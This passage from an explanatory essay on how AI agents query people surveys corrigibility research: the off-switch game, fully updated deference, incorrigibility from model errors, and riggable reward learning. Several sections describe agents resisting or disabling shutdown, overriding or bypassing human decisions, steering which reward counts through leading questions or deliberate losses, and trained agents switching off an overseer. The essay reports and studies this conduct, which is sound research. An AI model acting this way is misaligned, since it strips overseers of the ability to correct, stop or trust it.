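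If the user will answer questions about only a few features, the agent picks the set with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much better the agent could have done by asking about another set of the same size, and the maximum is the largest regret across all possible combinations of permissions. Suppose the robot may ask about two carpets. Crossing carpet 1 would save 6 minutes, and crossing carpets 2 and 3 together would save 8. If the robot asks about 1 and 2, it may miss the 8-minute saving, because the user might forbid crossing 1 but allow crossing 2 and 3. If it asks about 2 and 3, the most it can miss is the 6 minutes from carpet 1, so it should ask about 2 and 3. This calculation doesn't need probabilities for the user's answers, whereas calculating the value of information does.

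Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a query with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than checking every set. It beat a simpler greedy method by the most when there were ten relevant carpets and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even choosing carpets at random worked well.

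With this method, a badly chosen question wastes the user's time but can't make the agent unsafe, because the agent still changes only what it has permission to change. The rules can also be finer than "free" or "locked". For example, a user may allow the robot to open a door as long as it closes the door again before it finishes.

The main weakness is that the method depends on its list of features. If the list leaves out the cat, the robot may let the cat escape while obeying every rule. The method also compares each feature with its starting value, the same baseline that caused trouble in the sushi restaurant, so if the user opens a locked door, the resulting state is forbidden even though the robot did nothing.

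In some houses, no plan changes only free features. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same team, addresses this case with an agent that tries to ask the fewest questions, on average, needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

### How long to wait

Suppose the robot with the papers can wait safely. Acting now is worth 3, acting after an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 6.8, and asking costs 1. If the delay causes a total loss of D, asking and waiting is better when

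6.8 − 1 − D > 3, or D < 2.8.

If the robot loses 0.4 for each hour of delay and expects an answer within seven hours, it should ask. Once it has asked, it can't recover the loss from asking, so the limit on further loss rises to 3.8. Useful work while it waits, such as dusting, reduces D and makes a longer wait worthwhile.

Sometimes the loss from delay comes all at once. Suppose the rubbish lorry comes at five o'clock, and after that the robot can't throw the papers away. If it then hears "rubbish", the best remaining action is to stack them. An answer after five would leave the robot with an expected payoff of 3.64, or 2.64 after subtracting 1 for asking, which is less than the 3 it could have got by acting at once. The robot should therefore ask only if the owner is likely to reply before five.

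### When no answer comes

The owner may never reply. If the chance of a reply is q and the robot acts on its best guess when none comes, asking is worthwhile when D is below 3.8q − 1. That limit is 2.8 when a reply is certain and 0.9 when q is 50%. If q is below about 26%, the robot shouldn't ask even if waiting does no harm, assuming that the question takes up the owner's attention whether or not they reply.

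Silence is evidence that no reply is coming. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner has seen the question. If they have, there is a 50% chance that they reply in any hour. Otherwise they will never reply. Another hour of waiting is worth 3.8 times the chance of a reply in that hour.

| Hours of silence | Chance that the owner has seen the question | Chance of a reply in the next hour | Value of waiting another hour |
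|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 1.52 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.38 |

If the robot loses 0.4 for each hour it waits, it should stop waiting after four hours. Asking is still worthwhile with this deadline. The robot gets a reply 75% of the time and waits 2.3 hours on average, so it gains 2.85 from the answers but loses 0.92 through delay and 1 by asking the question.

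At the deadline, the robot can ask someone else. If a housemate is right 70% of the time, their answer is worth 2.2, which may justify interrupting them. For urgent matters, the robot should contact both people at the start, since asking them in turn adds the two waits together.

If nobody replies, the agent needs a fallback that people agreed on before it started work. People can choose one better beforehand than the agent can in the middle of a problem, because they know which processes will be running and who will depend on them. The car might pull over at the next safe place, and the drug pump might continue at the last prescribed rate and sound an alarm. The robot can file the papers and leave a note saying where they are, because filing has the highest expected payoff without an answer and the owner can reverse it.

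Silence shouldn't count as permission. If it did, an agent could get approval for anything by asking at three in the morning.

A fallback can fail in the same way as the null action, because people choose it for situations they foresee, and queries about rival candidates tend to arise in unforeseen ones. Before waiting, the agent should evaluate the fallback under each surviving candidate. If any candidate scores it as disastrous, the agent should send the question to several people at once and take any reversible step that postpones the deadline.

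## Will the agent want to ask, wait and accept the answer?

A plan for asking and waiting is useful only if the agent follows it. An agent that pursues a reward has some reason not to follow it, because the answer may forbid what the agent was about to do. Designers could require permission, but a capable agent may find a way round a rule that lowers its reward. A more ambitious approach is to give the agent an objective under which asking and obeying increase its reward.

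### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains that the agent has to learn it by observing and interacting with the person. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for these games.) The person's answers are evidence about the reward function, which the agent needs to know.

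*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. Only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a query with two possible answers, "go ahead" and "stop".

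A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Let G be the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is, and let L be the probability that U is negative times the average loss when it is. The three options are then worth:

- acting: G − L
- switching off: 0
- deferring: G

Deferring beats acting by L and switching off by G. Neither number can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of G and L. The same reasoning shows that free information can't harm an ideal agent. The advantage depends on the person's decision reflecting U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whatever U was, waiting for it would never beat the better of the other two options.

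*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so booking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18. If Rob is more confident in the hotel and puts its value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so the advantage of deferring falls from 8 to 0.5.

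Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Deferring is then worth (1 − e)G − eL, and it beats booking only if e is below L / (G + L). That limit is about 31% for the unsure Rob and 1.2% for the confident one.

| Chance that Alice errs | Advantage of deferring, unsure Rob | Advantage of deferring, confident Rob |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.1 |
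| 10% | 5.4 | −3.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | −7.7 |
| 40% | −2.4 | −15.9 |

Errors do less harm if Alice makes them only when the choice is close. Say she flips a coin when the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her and is right the rest of the time. In the confident case, she then errs 5% of the time, and deferring still has an advantage of 0.375. If errors were equally frequent but spread evenly over all values, deferring would have a disadvantage of 1.55.

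Good's theorem covers agents that are free to ignore an answer, but deferring means obeying it, so the negative numbers in the table don't contradict the theorem. If Alice errs 20% of the time and the confident Rob hears "no", Bayes' rule still gives the hotel an expected value of about 30. Rob would be willing to ask, but it would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Neth makes the same point with a noisy channel on which Rob sometimes mishears "yes" as "no". A penalty for asking has a similar effect. If asking reduced the payoff by 1, the confident Rob would book without asking even if Alice never erred.

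Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for people who err mostly on near-ties. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's decision depending on U, and the second is what the robot would lose if the same number of corrections were made at random. If the person decides by coin flip, the slope is zero and deferring loses half of |μ|. Ignoring the person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

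In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### When the agent expects to learn nothing more

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose Rob could disable its switch, learn exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice by reading a month of her messages, and then decide. To the unsure Rob, this plan is worth 18. Deferring to Alice is also worth 18 if she never errs, but only 17.7 if she errs 1% of the time. Once Rob had read the messages, it would gain nothing from leaving the switch enabled.

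This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent defers while it expects to learn from people's decisions, and it stops once it has learned all it can. It may resist even earlier, because being switched off now would prevent it from using what it expects to learn. To prevent this, designers could try to make the agent believe that it can't learn the reward by observing people, but it would then have less reason to think that people's decisions reflect the reward, and so less reason to defer.

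Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent that has learned the right reward no longer needs correction, and that no rational agent would keep deferring to someone it knew to be mistaken. This reply works only if the agent has learned the right reward. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Russell's centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation (MIRI). In its example, an AI meant to optimise human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask about the colour and accept the answer, but no reason to accept "no paperclips", because all of its candidate rewards favour paperclips. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may attribute their request for chocolate to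 a cognitive bias.

So the dispute depends largely on whether designers can give the agent a set of candidates that includes the right one.

### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can defeat an off switch. A system chooses between a safe action, which always has a reward of 1, and a risky one, whose reward is equally likely to be 2 or −50. The person knows which it will be and gives an order. In 10% of systems, a sign error makes the system expect a reward of 54 when the true reward is −50. Such a system expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes it whatever the person orders.

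The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the system's average. Even if the system got 2 in every other case, its average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system expects 0 from shutting down and more from carrying on. The theorem about deferring doesn't apply, because one of its assumptions is that the agent draws correct conclusions about the reward.

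If designers hard-code the system to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the faulty system can avoid the states in which the button works. Carey also tested two ways of changing the reward:

- A large reward for shutting down makes working systems shut down too.
- A payment equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down removes most of its reason to avoid the button, but it will still do so if the detour earns it slightly more.

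Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something small that designers can verify, rather than on the whole reward model being right.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much obedience is desirable. A person who sometimes makes mistakes gives orders, and the robot uses them to infer how much weight the person's reward gives each feature. If the robot's model is correct, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

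A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. A robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features that the robot knows. No weights make the middle action strictly better than the other two, so the robot will not follow an order to take it. But the person may have a good reason for the order, based on a third feature that the robot doesn't know.

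Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model lacks features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how often it would have followed each order if that had been the first it received. A robot that picks the weights under which the orders are most probable should nearly always follow a first order, so if it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks features and it should keep obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. Carey objects that any such check leaves the agent exposed to errors the check wasn't designed to detect.

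### When the person and the agent know different things

An agent with a perfect model may still have a reason to bypass a rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while her assistant knows only whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

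| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy for both of them, the assistant acts without asking half the time. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2.

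Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. Short of that, giving the person more information makes the agent defer less in some games, and so does letting the two exchange a limited message. An agent that bypasses people for their own good makes supervision harder, because someone who can't see its reasons can't easily tell it from a faulty one.

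### Agents that don't value answers

Neth also questions the assumptions about rationality. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a sensible agent would have some doubt that it will update correctly. Any such doubt can make it rational to reject an answer in some situations.

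These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often. An agent's small doubt about its own updating should matter only when the agent has little to gain from asking.

Some recent proposals rely less on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several rewards lexicographically, so no amount of a lower-ranked reward can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. An agent that ranked a working off switch above its task would keep the switch working even when it was sure about the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. Besides uncertainty, its title names preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities in which some things outweigh any amount of others. Both approaches still need a correct definition of a working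 switch, and that definition could contain a mistake like the one in Carey's example.

### Choosing the question that picks the reward

In an assistance game, answers reveal the reward but don't change it. A system can instead let the answer determine the reward. ACE's agent in *CoinRun* did this when it trained on whichever candidate the person picked, though it had no influence over the question. If it also chose the question, it could gain by choosing one that leads to a reward that is easy to earn.

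Suppose a household robot can earn a reward of 10 under "keep the desk clear" and 4 under "sort every paper", and its owner's answer to a question decides which reward counts. The answer has an 80% chance of selecting the clear desk if the robot asks whether the mess is annoying, but only a 30% chance if it asks whether any papers might be important. The robot expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from the first question and 5.8 from the second, so it asks about the mess. It can influence the result this way without lying, and the owner may answer either question sincerely.

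Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that an agent that updates its values is selecting the values it will come to have. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this precise. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward R after a history h of actions and observations. The agent maximises

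Σ P(h) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over rewards. Its actions affect h, so they affect which reward counts as well as how much of it the agent collects.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where the sum runs over possible environments μ. A process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected reward function, averaged over what the agent might learn, and unriggable if they can't.

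In the paper's example, a child can ask either its mother or its father, and adopts whichever career that parent names. A banker's reward is easy to earn and yields 10, while a doctor's yields 1.

| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
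| Each equally likely to name either, independently | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the second row, the child can't push the odds towards banking. But if the parents disagree, its career depends on whom it asks, so facts about the world alone don't determine the reward. This can also cause trouble, as in another of the paper's examples, where a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can switch the reward to a win for the other side. The switch leaves white and black equally likely to be the side whose win counts, but the agent makes it anyway and then loses on purpose, because losing is easier.

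In the third row, the child will ask its mother even if asking her gives 1 less reward than asking its father under either career, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and 1 from asking him. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward under all of its candidate rewards in this way. With any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would make the best policy do so.

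The experimenters also trained agents by trial and error on a grid of 12 squares with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They scored an agent that asked nobody by the average of the two rewards. They scored the comparison agent by what the mother would say, whether or not it asked her, and counted this as the correct reward.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Score by its own measure | Correct reward | Comparison agent |
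|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent asked a pointless question, since the mother's answer was certain. In the second, it avoided a question because the answer would have left it with the harder reward.

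### What it costs to remove the influence

The comparison agent illustrates a general remedy, defining the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that reward itself. But if it must maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

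This remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues. Designers must define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, in terms that still work in new situations. Those definitions can splinter like any others. If they do, people may want to change the process, but an uninfluenceable agent has no reason to let them. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that may influence how people correct it and one that may refuse correction.

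The incentive to prefer an easy candidate arises when the same score governs both the questions and the later actions. A separate component that chooses questions for their information gain, and earns nothing from the agent's reward, doesn't have that incentive. It could still produce leading questions by accident, and the agent could still influence people between questions. Neth points out that even an agent that accepts shutdown might try to change Alice's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

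### From idealised agents to trained ones

The results about deferring are theorems about agents that maximise expected utility, and the failures that Carey and Garber et al. describe come from calculations about similar agents. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Milli et al.'s evidence on missing features comes from simulations with an artificial person. Trained agents did ask pointless questions and avoid others, but only in a tiny world designed to produce this behaviour.

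Researchers have also applied assistance games to larger trained systems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, an assistant that helped effectively in *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Helping well is weaker evidence about whether an agent would accept being switched off.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tested that more directly with small simulated agents. A "child" agent earns its own reward, but a "mother" can interrupt this with requests, and the child can switch her off. In one set of conditions, all five agents trained under each condition frequently switched her off when their own reward was high. In another set, the probability of switching her off rounded to zero. The paper warns that the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward to protect the mother reliably.

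Training can therefore change whether an agent accepts supervision, and designers could reward deference directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty to produce it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this approach the strongest reply to its own doubts about human override, but says it may fail in situations unlike those in training. If people could enforce every answer during training, the data would fit both "accept people's answers" and "accept people's answers when they can enforce them".
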